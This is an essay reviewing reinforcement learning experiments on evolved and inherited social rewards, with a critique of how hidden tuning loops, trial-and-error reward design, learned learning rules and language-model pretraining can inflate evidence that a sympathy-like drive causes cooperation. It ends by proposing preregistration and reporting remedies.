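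According to *Out of Control*, Ackley also tried to improve an evolved genome by hand. He noticed that his most successful creatures had left some resources unused, so he edited their genes to exploit them. The edited creatures scored higher than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is one anecdote from one simulated world, but it shows that an inherited trait can look better or worse depending on whether the experimenter scores individuals or groups.

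### Evolving a reward for cooperation

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, scored both. They used Cleanup and Harvest, the apple games in which hand-written guilt and envy had produced cooperation, and let evolution look for the social reward. Each agent learns from its reward in the game plus an intrinsic reward:

$$u_i = \mathbf{v}^{\mathsf T}\,\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

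The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains one number for each of the five players, with the agent's own number first. In the main version, each number is a running total of that player's rewards that fades by 2.5% per step. $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the weights of a two-layer network with two hidden units, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. The weights comprise 14 numbers, all of which can evolve. Depending on their values, an agent might be rewarded or penalized when others do well.

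The program drew five policies at a time from a population of 50 to play episodes of 1,000 steps, with 500 games running in parallel. The policies learned by reinforcement throughout. From time to time, the program copied successful agents over unsuccessful ones and slightly changed settings such as the learning rate. An agent's fitness was a moving average of the apples it collected, minus the usual penalties from the beam. The intrinsic reward did not count toward fitness.

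Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom. Under random matching, any five agents could meet, while under assortative matching the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbors in the ranking. In Cleanup, it ranked agents by the number of steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode. In Harvest, it placed agents higher if they had collected less than the average player.

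They also varied whether each agent had its own reward network or all the players in a game shared one. An individual reward network spread when its agent scored well. Shared reward networks formed a separate population, and the program picked one for each game and gave it to all five players. Policies still spread according to their own scores, but a shared reward network spread according to the total score of the players who had used it.

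| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Individual | No better | Moderately better |
| Assortative | None | No better | No better |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared | Very high | Very high |

The first row is the baseline. A group scores 400 in Harvest when everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. Shared networks did as well as assortative matching with individual networks, and about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

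Another version of the reward used each player's *expected* future rewards instead of recent ones. It did worse and was less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is because the reward is of little use until the agents have learned to predict well. Sympathy Reward also relies on a learned predictor, so it could have the same problem.

The evolved numbers differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, and agents were in effect rewarded when others were rewarded. In Harvest, both units had a strong influence, in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents there also needed some way to keep others from taking too many apples. A proposal about human drives could not use a different formula for each game, so testing each evolved reward in the other game would be useful.

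### What caused the cooperation?

The two rows of the table for agents without reward networks are good evidence that the evolved reward mattered. These agents also inherited policies, but they never became cooperative under either kind of matching. The social reward was absent from the entire outer loop in these runs, not just from the last generation, so inherited policies alone were not enough to produce cooperation in this setup.

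The results of Wang and colleagues don't show that the final reward is sufficient to produce the agents' behavior. When the program copied a successful agent, the copy received every weight the agent had learned, so no copy started as an untrained learner. The final policies came from training under a long series of earlier rewards. An early reward might have taught agents to clean the river, and the last one might only have kept them from forgetting. Passing on learned weights is Lamarckian inheritance, which can be powerful. *Out of Control* describes another experiment by Ackley and Littman, with about a million individuals on 16,000 processors, in which Lamarckian inheritance found solutions almost twice as good as Darwinian inheritance did.

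One could also describe the experiment as 50 very long lives with occasional transplants, because learning never starts over. Described this way, it shows that a *changing* reward can lead a population to cooperation, but not whether the reward at the end of the series could do the same for a newborn.

Keeping policies and rewards in separate populations partly answers this worry. A policy spread only if it collected many apples for itself, and an agent that waits in the field while others clean generally collects more than the cleaners. Selection on policies therefore favored free riders, so it is unlikely to have built the cooperation into them. The program also kept pairing each reward network with different policies, so a reward that worked only with one policy's behavior would have scored badly. Wang and colleagues argue that this prevents rewards from overfitting to particular policies.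 But every policy in the pool was experienced, so a reward could work with all 50 of them and still teach a random network nothing useful.

A more basic limitation is that the shared rewards were selected on the group's total score, which is also the measure of success. As with the evolved Pong rewards, such a success would be poor support for a drive proposed in advance. The shared condition also both gave all five players the same reward and used the group's score for selection. Wang and colleagues did not test either change alone, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

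Assortative matching raises a different problem, because it benefits agents that clean by placing them with other cleaners in later episodes. The learning algorithm can hardly respond to this benefit, since it discounts rewards by 1% per step and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value. Selection can respond, because fitness averages over many episodes. The evolved reward then gives the agent an immediate reason to do what will benefit it later. This would explain why matching had no effect without reward networks, and it suggests that the evolved rewards contributed to cooperation. But matching had already made cooperation benefit the agent, so the result provides little evidence about whether generosity would evolve without that benefit.

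At every step, each policy network receives the last intrinsic reward as an input, so a trained policy may use it as information about how the other players are doing. A reward removal test that set this number to zero in the final agents would remove that information as well as the reward's effect on learning. A fairer test would remove the reward only from the learning rule and still send it to the policy.

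The most useful experiment would freeze the final reward network, train randomly initialized policies under it, and compare them with policies trained without a social reward. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment. In Cleanup, the new policies would probably learn to clean, because Hughes and colleagues' agents learned to do so from scratch under a similar hand-written reward. The evolved reward also takes only the players' rewards as input and has 14 parameters, so it can't encode how to reach the river. The result in Harvest is harder to predict, because guilt alone helped untrained agents only a little there and the evolved reward was more complicated.

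### Helping when it costs more

Another way to investigate an agent's motives is to make it harder for the agent to be kind. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, borrowed the idea from experiments that measure how hard an animal will work for a reward. They give the example of a charity volunteer who may only want to impress a date. If the volunteer leaves as soon as the date does, people will think less of the volunteering.

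The simulated world has a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat all of it, but can't tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, and its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed only 30% of the time. In a helping event, the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks that fruit and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

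To make helping a greater sacrifice, the experimenters put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent could eat well among the red fruit, so helping meant a long walk without food. The agents trained with deserts of various widths up to 15 squares. In the tests, their weights were fixed and the deserts had new widths, up to 20 squares. Like an RL² agent, the tall agent could adapt to a new desert only through its network's memory.

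The tall agent's reward included the guilt term from inequity aversion, with a strength $\beta$ of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. As the desert grew, the agent with $\beta = 0.75$ consistently helped more than the agent with $\beta = 0.5$. The agent with $\beta = 0.25$ stopped helping altogether once helping required a greater sacrifice.

The ordering is what one would expect if guilt produced the helping. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiment had only one tall agent at each strength, and Lange and Sprekeler's thousand networks show how much agents can differ through their random starting weights alone. The experiment also had no agent with $\beta = 0$, so it compared different amounts of guilt rather than guilt with no guilt.

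Even 0.25 is a lot of guilt, because the running totals fade by only 2.5% per step. If the tall agent stays ahead, the guilt from one extra fruit eventually adds up to 10 times the reward for eating it, before discounting, so it would be misleading to call this agent nearly selfish. The agent can also avoid guilt by eating less instead of helping. If it stood still in the red patch, it would feel no guilt and help nobody, much as an agent with Sympathy Reward might look away from a suffering friend. Counting only helping events would miss this, so the tests should also record how much the tall agent eats.

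Mao, Reinecke and colleagues set two conditions for calling one agent's behavior more moral than another's. The agent must be less sensitive to the burden of helping, and it must still respond sensibly to burdens when its behavior is morally neutral. The second condition is needed because an agent that crosses the desert to help might cross it for any goal, or might be bad at changing its plans. The researchers tested only the first condition, so they draw no conclusion yet about their agents' morality.

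Meeting both conditions still wouldn't show where the helping came from. An agent that inherited a fixed habit of fetching fruit for a struggling companion, but was flexible about everything else, would pass. It would help even at great sacrifice and respond sensibly to changes in how hard its own food was to get. Animal researchers instead treat persistence as a sign of habit, because a habit continues after the action stops bringing a benefit, while a purposeful action ends. Persistent helping could therefore come from a strong motive or from a habit that has nothing to do with the companion's welfare.

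The test doesn't assume that behavior is either learned or innate, so researchers can use it on both people and machines. For the same reason, it can't show how the behavior arose. If the agent's life includes its training, it may have learned to help through guilt during that life. If each test episode counts as a life, the agent was born with its helpful tendencies in its weights. Both descriptions fit the same program and predict the same behavior in the desert.

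### Rewards revised at every birth

In the experiments described so far, random mutation changed the inherited reward, or a person set it. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, lets a parent's experience change the reward its offspring inherit. The creatures, called Ents, live for up to 200 seconds in a simulated physical world where they eat, mate and pick things up. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven parts, including food eaten, offspring produced, pain, and coins collected. Coins are useless, but their initial weight is 0.3, the same as the weight for food.

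An Ent inherits its reward coefficients from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. It also inherits genes from both parents that affect traits such as body size and lifespan. When an Ent becomes a mother, the program compares the reward she has collected with the amount expected at her age. If she has collected more from coins than expected, for example, her offspring get a slightly higher coefficient for coins and a higher expectation. If she has collected less, both go down. Every coefficient can change in this way except the one for pain, which stays fixed.

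Bailey then added large numbers of coins to the world. Ents that chase coins have less time to eat and mate. At a constant supply of 50 or more coins every ten seconds, the population always died out. In the main experiment, the supply rose gradually from 10 to well over 100. All 80 populations with fixed coefficients collapsed, whether or not they could learn or evolve their bodies. When the coefficients could change and the genes could not, 18 of 22 populations survived. The coefficient for coins fell to about 0.04 or less, and Ents stopped leaving food to chase coins.

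The comparison isolates the effect of changing the reward quite well, because all the populations began with the same trained policy and those that kept learning under a fixed reward still died out. But it doesn't test an untrained learner, because all Ents share one policy that had already learned to eat, mate and collect coins before the experiment began. Even a newborn therefore acts with the skill of an adult.

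Because all Ents share one policy and an Ent doesn't observe its own reward coefficients, two Ents with very different coefficients have the same tendencies in the same situation. Each coefficient affects behavior only through the training of the shared policy, a process Bailey describes as a kind of majority vote. If one of the coefficients were for sympathy, an Ent with a high value would be no kinder than an Ent with a value of zero. This may be a reasonable model of a population that learns collectively, but it can't show how a drive affects the individual that has it.

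In another experiment, Bailey began with Ents that had never seen a coin and had a coin coefficient of 0.001. When ordinary coins appeared, the Ents ignored them. When the coins acted as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, the coefficient rose to its maximum of 1 and the Ents learned to collect them. The increasing reward for coins may have taught them to do this, but vitamins also led to more offspring, which the Ents already found rewarding, so they might have learned to collect vitamins anyway. A run with vitamins and the coefficient held at 0.001 would separate these explanations.

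Ents could also give each other objects and send signals, and the initial reward included a small coefficient for each kind of object or service they could exchange. Bailey found no major consistent trends in this behavior. The experiments show that an inherited reward can adapt to a new danger, but they provide no example of a social drive emerging.

Allowing the genes to evolve along with the reward made the results harder to interpret. When the coin supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died, although most had survived without genetic evolution. When it rose more slowly, 9 of 12 survived, and the coin coefficient again fell to about 0.03. In the example that Bailey describes in detail, the population later grew much larger and the Ents collected nearly every coin. Their bodies had become smaller, and there were probably so many of them that one was usually close to a coin when it fell.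 Someone who counted only the coins collected would have missed that the drive to collect them had weakened.

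## Tuning and pretraining as uncounted outer loops

The experiments with inherited rewards all include an outer loop by design, but a study can also contain one unintentionally. Suppose a researcher gives Sympathy Reward to an untrained learner with $w = 0.1$, and the agent ignores its companion. The researcher raises $w$ to 0.5, then lowers the learning rate, then moves the companion's room closer to the food. On the thirtieth attempt the agent opens the door, and the paper describes that attempt. Every agent started from random weights and inherited nothing from the others, but the researcher still ran an outer loop by adjusting the setup across thirty lifetimes and keeping what scored well.

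Hughes and colleagues at least reported the grid search behind their envy and guilt coefficients, but many such searches are informal. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who train self-driving systems how they chose their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had written a reward, trained an agent, then changed the reward by hand until the agent drove well enough. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. Readers of the other nine couldn't see the full final specification, let alone the discarded ones.

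### Rewards that fit one learner

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found the same habit more widely. Of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward. The researchers then measured the effects of this practice in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, where the score is again the number of steps without hunger. They excluded rewards that obviously favored staying at the water, which left 5,196, and trained ten Q-learning agents on each one under several settings.

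A reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that a random pair of rewards had the same order under both settings about 53.5% of the time. The correlation between two learning rates was 0.11. Correlations between algorithms were similarly weak, ranging from −0.08 to 0.25 for pairs of four algorithms tested on 107 expert-written rewards.

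Some of this disagreement must be noise, since ten agents give only a rough average. The right comparison would be the correlation between two separate sets of ten runs under the *same* setting, which would also be below 1. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Booth and colleagues retrained agents 1,000 times on a reward that gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 steps. With 0.99, they did so on about 13,000.

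A researcher who tunes Sympathy Reward with one algorithm may therefore get a formula that suits that algorithm. The formula would be weak evidence about a brain, whose learning rule surely differs from all four algorithms. The same finding is also a reason not to reject a proposal hastily, because a reward that fails with PPO may work well with Q-learning.

In the second half of the study, thirty participants, mostly graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid. The designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. Participants tried about four different rewards each. Twenty-two of them tried several and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice when tested with a standard version of at least one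 of three algorithms. This criterion is rather generous, because someone who discarded three rewards gave the researchers nine chances to find a better one. Luck may therefore account for some of the 15.

53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in some layouts. One participant's reward made it best to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had rated how good each situation was, forgetting that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The same mistake is easy to make with Sympathy Reward. A programmer might naturally give 0.5 whenever a friend looks content and 1 for a meal. If a meal takes ten steps to fetch and the sympathy reward requires having the friend in mind, an agent might collect more reward by watching its contented friend than by fetching food. The programmer would probably notice and lower $w$, which is another iteration of the outer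 loop.

### How much the best result overstates the effect

A short calculation shows how large the distortion from selection can be. Suppose a social reward really adds 5 percentage points to sharing, whatever the settings. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is less than the 33 points in Metoyer's task. For each of $K$ settings, the researcher trains $n$ agents with the reward and $n$ without it, subtracts one average from the other, and publishes the setting with the largest difference. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the published effect averages

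$$5 + m_K \cdot 20\sqrt{2/n}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.75 for 200.

| Settings tried, $K$ | Published effect with 5 runs per cell | Published effect with 20 runs per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 24 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 33 points | 19 points |
| 200 | 40 points | 22 points |

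A search can easily reach 50 settings, since five values of $w$, five learning rates and two worlds are enough. Going from 1 setting to 10 adds more exaggeration than going from 10 to 200. Using four times as many runs halves it.

Some values of $w$ will work better than others, so assuming that all settings are equally good is too pessimistic. Suppose the true effects vary around 5 points with a standard deviation of 5. With 50 settings and five runs per cell, the winning setting's published effect then averages about 36 points and its true effect about 9. The winning setting is typically better than average, but most of its published effect is still luck. If the settings share random seeds or a single control group, their errors are correlated and the exaggeration is usually smaller.

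Booth and colleagues report an example of this, though they don't present it as one. From 107 expert rewards, they picked one that had done extremely well with one algorithm (an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over ten runs) and extremely badly with another (an average of 107 steps over ten runs). When they repeated the comparison with 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was still real, but it shrank by nearly half.

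Noise can also make a study rank algorithms in the wrong order. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small worlds, which gave them a reliable ranking in each. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few of those runs at random, choosing the best settings from them and ranking the algorithms. In a world where the agent walks along a cliff, the ranking was wrong in 54% of simulated papers with three runs per setting and 14% of those with 30. In an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the figures were 7% and 0%. A social world with several learners is likely to be noisier than any of these.

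Choosing worlds after seeing the results has the same effect as choosing settings. Patterson and colleagues point out that this biases the sample toward worlds where the algorithm does well. If a researcher builds six worlds with companions and reports only the two in which the agents became kind, the researcher has in effect selected the worlds to fit the drive.

### Tuning over the whole lifetime

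Even a researcher who uses plenty of runs may tune on information that the agent's designer shouldn't have. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, criticize lifetime tuning, the standard practice of testing every setting over an agent's entire life and then reporting performance over a life of the same length in the same world. They study continual learning, in which an agent must keep adapting for as long as it runs. With lifetime tuning, all the algorithms they compared did equally well. When they allowed tuning on only a fraction of the lifetime, algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones, a difference that lifetime tuning had hidden.

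An earlier version, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi and colleagues, 2024), describes the alternative. If the experiment lasts $n$ steps, the researcher may test settings on only the first $k$ percent of them. The researcher then fixes the best settings and runs new agents with them for all $n$ steps.

In one of the test worlds, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps two entries in its observations swap places. A lifetime lasted 10 million steps and tuning covered the first 100,000, so $k$ was 1. Agents with the chosen settings learned quickly at first, but their performance later collapsed. Tuning on those early steps selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the full lifetime selected 0.0001. Longer tuning generally improved performance over the whole lifetime. Several methods for keeping a network able to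 learn, such as a penalty for moving far from its initial weights, prevented much of the collapse, though which ones worked depended on the world.

Suppose a researcher tunes a sympathetic agent's settings, including its learning rate, until it shares food in its first thousand encounters. The same settings might leave it unable to learn later, when a companion's needs change. An observer who saw the agent become indifferent as an adult might blame the sympathetic drive, although the learning rate was at fault. Tuning over the agent's whole life would avoid that problem, but the researcher could then pick whichever settings happened to keep it kind until the end.

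A reasonable objection to applying the $k$-percent rule to innate drives is that evolution tuned animals over complete lifetimes, so a newborn's learning rate may well suit old age as well as youth. But evolution tuned it on the lives of the animal's ancestors, never on the life it is about to live. The closest equivalent is to tune over full lifetimes in one set of worlds and test in others. The $k$-percent rule is still useful when there is only one suitable world, or when the question is whether a drive can maintain kindness after the researcher stops watching.

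### Learning rules from earlier worlds

The selecting that a person has done so far can also be automated, with a program that searches for learning rules. An agent that uses a rule found this way can start with random weights and still benefit from billions of steps of earlier experience.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), an outer loop discovered both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The loop used only toy worlds, but the resulting rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that mutates the learning formulas. With a population of about 300, the search found good formulas after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. Its starting population included human designs such as DQN, so it also inherited some human trial and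 error.

The strongest example is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In place of a hand-written formula for updating an agent, DiscoRL uses a neural network called the meta-network. The discovery procedure runs as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule.
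2. Many agents, each in its own world, use it to update their policies and predictions.
3. The program measures how well the agents do and calculates how a small change in the meta-network would have improved their performance.
4. It makes that change, and the agents continue with the new rule.

One version of the DiscoRL rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. Another, Disco103, also used two collections of more varied worlds. Both rules can train new agents in games not used in the discovery. DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks, and it did better when the discovery included more worlds.

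The rule includes knowledge about what is worth predicting. Oh and colleagues gave the agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning and let the search determine how they were used. These predictions came to contain information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's policy would soon be. A new agent has none of this information in its weights, but the rule trains it to make these predictions from its first update.

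According to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total. GREMLIN itself used 224.8 million steps. Its evaluation freezes the rule and trains fresh agents for 4 million steps. Taken alone, that last stage meets the usual definition of a single-lifetime test with an untrained learner, even though the rule retains what was learned from the earlier experience.

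Whether this matters for a social drive depends on the environments used to discover the learning rule. Success in an ordinary Atari game doesn't depend on a companion's welfare, so Disco57 is unlikely to contain a hidden preference for helping. But a rule discovered in environments that rewarded cooperation could easily make helping quicker to learn than other behavior. People also developed and tuned hand-written rules such as PPO on popular benchmarks, though those benchmarks had little to do with kindness either.

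A learning rule discovered in single-agent environments can still change how agents cooperate. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to cook together in a cramped simulated kitchen. Some learned with Disco103, which is such a rule, and others with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. No agent was rewarded for caring about others. MAPPO agents scored 18.49 with their usual partner but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, which was 9.81 points worse than before training. They had settled into fixed routines and kept colliding with partners who didn't share them. Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, a loss of about 3.4 points.

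If a researcher had given Sympathy Reward to the Disco103 agents and compared them with ordinary MAPPO agents, the better teamwork with strangers would have seemed to come from the reward. The kitchen results don't fully isolate the learned rule's effect, because the two systems also differ in their networks and in how they reuse past experience. The safest way to test a drive is to run the learned rule with and without the social reward, then repeat both runs with a simple hand-written rule.

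### Agents that have read about kindness

Pretrained language models come with a much more relevant history. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Like an outer loop, it gives the agent weights that another process has already optimized before the experiment begins, though it isn't strictly one because no population of agents lives and dies. The text is full of people sharing food, comforting friends and feeling guilty. Developers usually train the model further to be helpful in conversation. When such an agent opens a door for its companion, it may be doing what helpful characters do in stories. GPT-4o-mini, in Pihlakas's sharing test, and the agents in *Learning to Make Friends* all began with weights trained this way.

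A researcher can add a drive to such an agent in two ways, which test different things. The first is to describe the drive in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it feels pain when its companion suffers. The model then plays a character with that trait, and no reward function is involved. Its behavior reflects how human writers expect sympathetic people to act. Those expectations may be accurate, but this method doesn't test the proposal, which is about how a reward shapes a learner.

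The other way is to train the model further with the social reward. This reward is real, but the model's earlier training can affect the result more than the reward does, as it did when random rewards improved a language model's mathematics. A reward loosely connected with helping might likewise bring out helpfulness the model had learned in pretraining. These experiments fill only the inherited-start row of the earlier two-by-two comparison. Nobody can fill the other row with the same kind of agent, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish.

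There is a strong reply in favor of pretrained agents. Learners that start from scratch struggle even to keep their own food level within healthy limits, and the other agents they meet are usually represented as colored squares. Human social drives operate among promises, gossip, apologies and absent friends, which a small grid world can't represent. A pretrained model can take part in all of these at once. It also has concepts of other people's emotions, so it is reasonable to use one to test Byrnes's idea of labeling learned concepts for the reward code, provided the claim is about how the formula works once the concepts exist, not how a child develops them.

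Some comparisons remain informative with these agents. Training copies of one model with the real reward, a sham reward and no social reward measures what the drive adds *to that model*. Training at several strengths of $w$ shows whether helping increases with the drive. Another useful test reverses the sign, so that the agent gets a reward when its companion is miserable. If the agent still helps just as much after long training, the reward has little effect on this learner, and its helping under the normal sign is weak evidence for the drive.

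In an unfamiliar world, the drive and the pretraining text can lead to different actions. Suppose the companion is an invented creature that suffers in company and recovers only when left alone in the dark. Stories suggest staying with a friend in distress, but an agent that learns from the creature's well-being should learn to leave. The instructions must not reveal this, or the model can simply follow them. It would also help to test saved versions of the model from different points in pretraining. If the reward produces helping only in versions trained on a great deal of human text, the drive depends on that training, and a claim about its effect on newborns would need other evidence.

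Comparing a pretrained agent that has a social reward with an untrained agent that lacks one is tempting but uninformative, because it would credit the reward with everything the first agent learned in pretraining.

### Keeping the search out of the result

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The first remedy is to write down the specification and the analysis before starting the runs that will be used as evidence. For Sympathy Reward, the document would contain the formula with its numbers, the learning rule and its settings, the length of a life, the worlds, the number of runs, and the behavior that would count as success or failure. The length of a life is included because it can decide the outcome. In a navigation task, Luo and Li found that MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps and Disco103 after about a million, so a researcher who chose the stopping point afterward could have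 reported either as the winner.

The choice of score matters for the same reason. In the shorter version of that task, pairs of Disco103 agents improved their joint score by 1.07. Luo and Li paired each agent's trained and untrained versions with both versions of its partner. With the untrained partner, the trained agent did 0.12 *worse* than its untrained version. The improvement came from the partner's learning and from how the two had adapted to each other. Because an untrained partner is unusual, Luo and Li also tested agents with a set of ten others. A study of sympathy could do the same before deciding which agent, if either, had become more helpful.

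Researchers can still explore before they fix everything for the final test. Luo and Li kept their exploratory runs separate from later confirmation runs, which used new random seeds and a preregistered analysis. The confirmation runs came in 12 matched blocks. A study of sympathy could use the same design, with each block containing one run with the social reward and one without, both starting from the same newborn weights. If the reward did nothing, either run in a block would be equally likely to show more helping, so there would be $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ equally likely patterns of which run showed more. If the run with the reward shows more helping in all 12 blocks, only that pattern and its mirror image are as extreme, so the probability of such a result by chance is $2/4{,}096$, or about 0.0005. The calculation is valid only if these are the first 12 blocks the researcher ran with that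 specification, and not the best 12 of several sets.

Researchers should also report how many rewards, settings, worlds and seeds they tried, including those in abandoned runs. A reader who knows the number of settings and the variation between runs can repeat the calculation above and judge how much of a published effect selection could explain. Researchers should report the same counts for the control, which needs as much tuning as the social reward.

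Tuning and testing should also use different worlds. Patterson and colleagues recommend trying each candidate setting a few times in several worlds, choosing the one with the best average score, and then running it about 100 more times in every world. Only one setting gets the extra runs, which keeps the computation manageable. This is a stricter test than tuning for each world separately. One algorithm looked reliable when they tuned it separately, but with one setting for all six worlds it did worse than random behavior in two of them. The procedure still tunes and tests in the same worlds, so the new runs reduce the influence of lucky seeds but can't show how the setting does in an unfamiliar world.

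For a social drive, a researcher could go further and tune the learner in worlds without companions, as suggested earlier for evolved newborns. The researcher would then freeze the learner's settings and introduce a companion and the social reward only in the test. But a new reward term changes the size of the rewards, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the old settings may then work badly. Testing a small set of learning rates, chosen beforehand and reported in full, would address this better than adjusting the settings after a failure.

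Booth and colleagues suggest that researchers define a reward twice, once to state the real task and once to help the algorithm learn. That is sensible in engineering, where researchers can change the second version freely. In a test of an innate specification, the reward the agent learns from is the proposal being tested, so researchers who add even a small bonus to speed up learning should do fresh runs in worlds that had no influence on the change.
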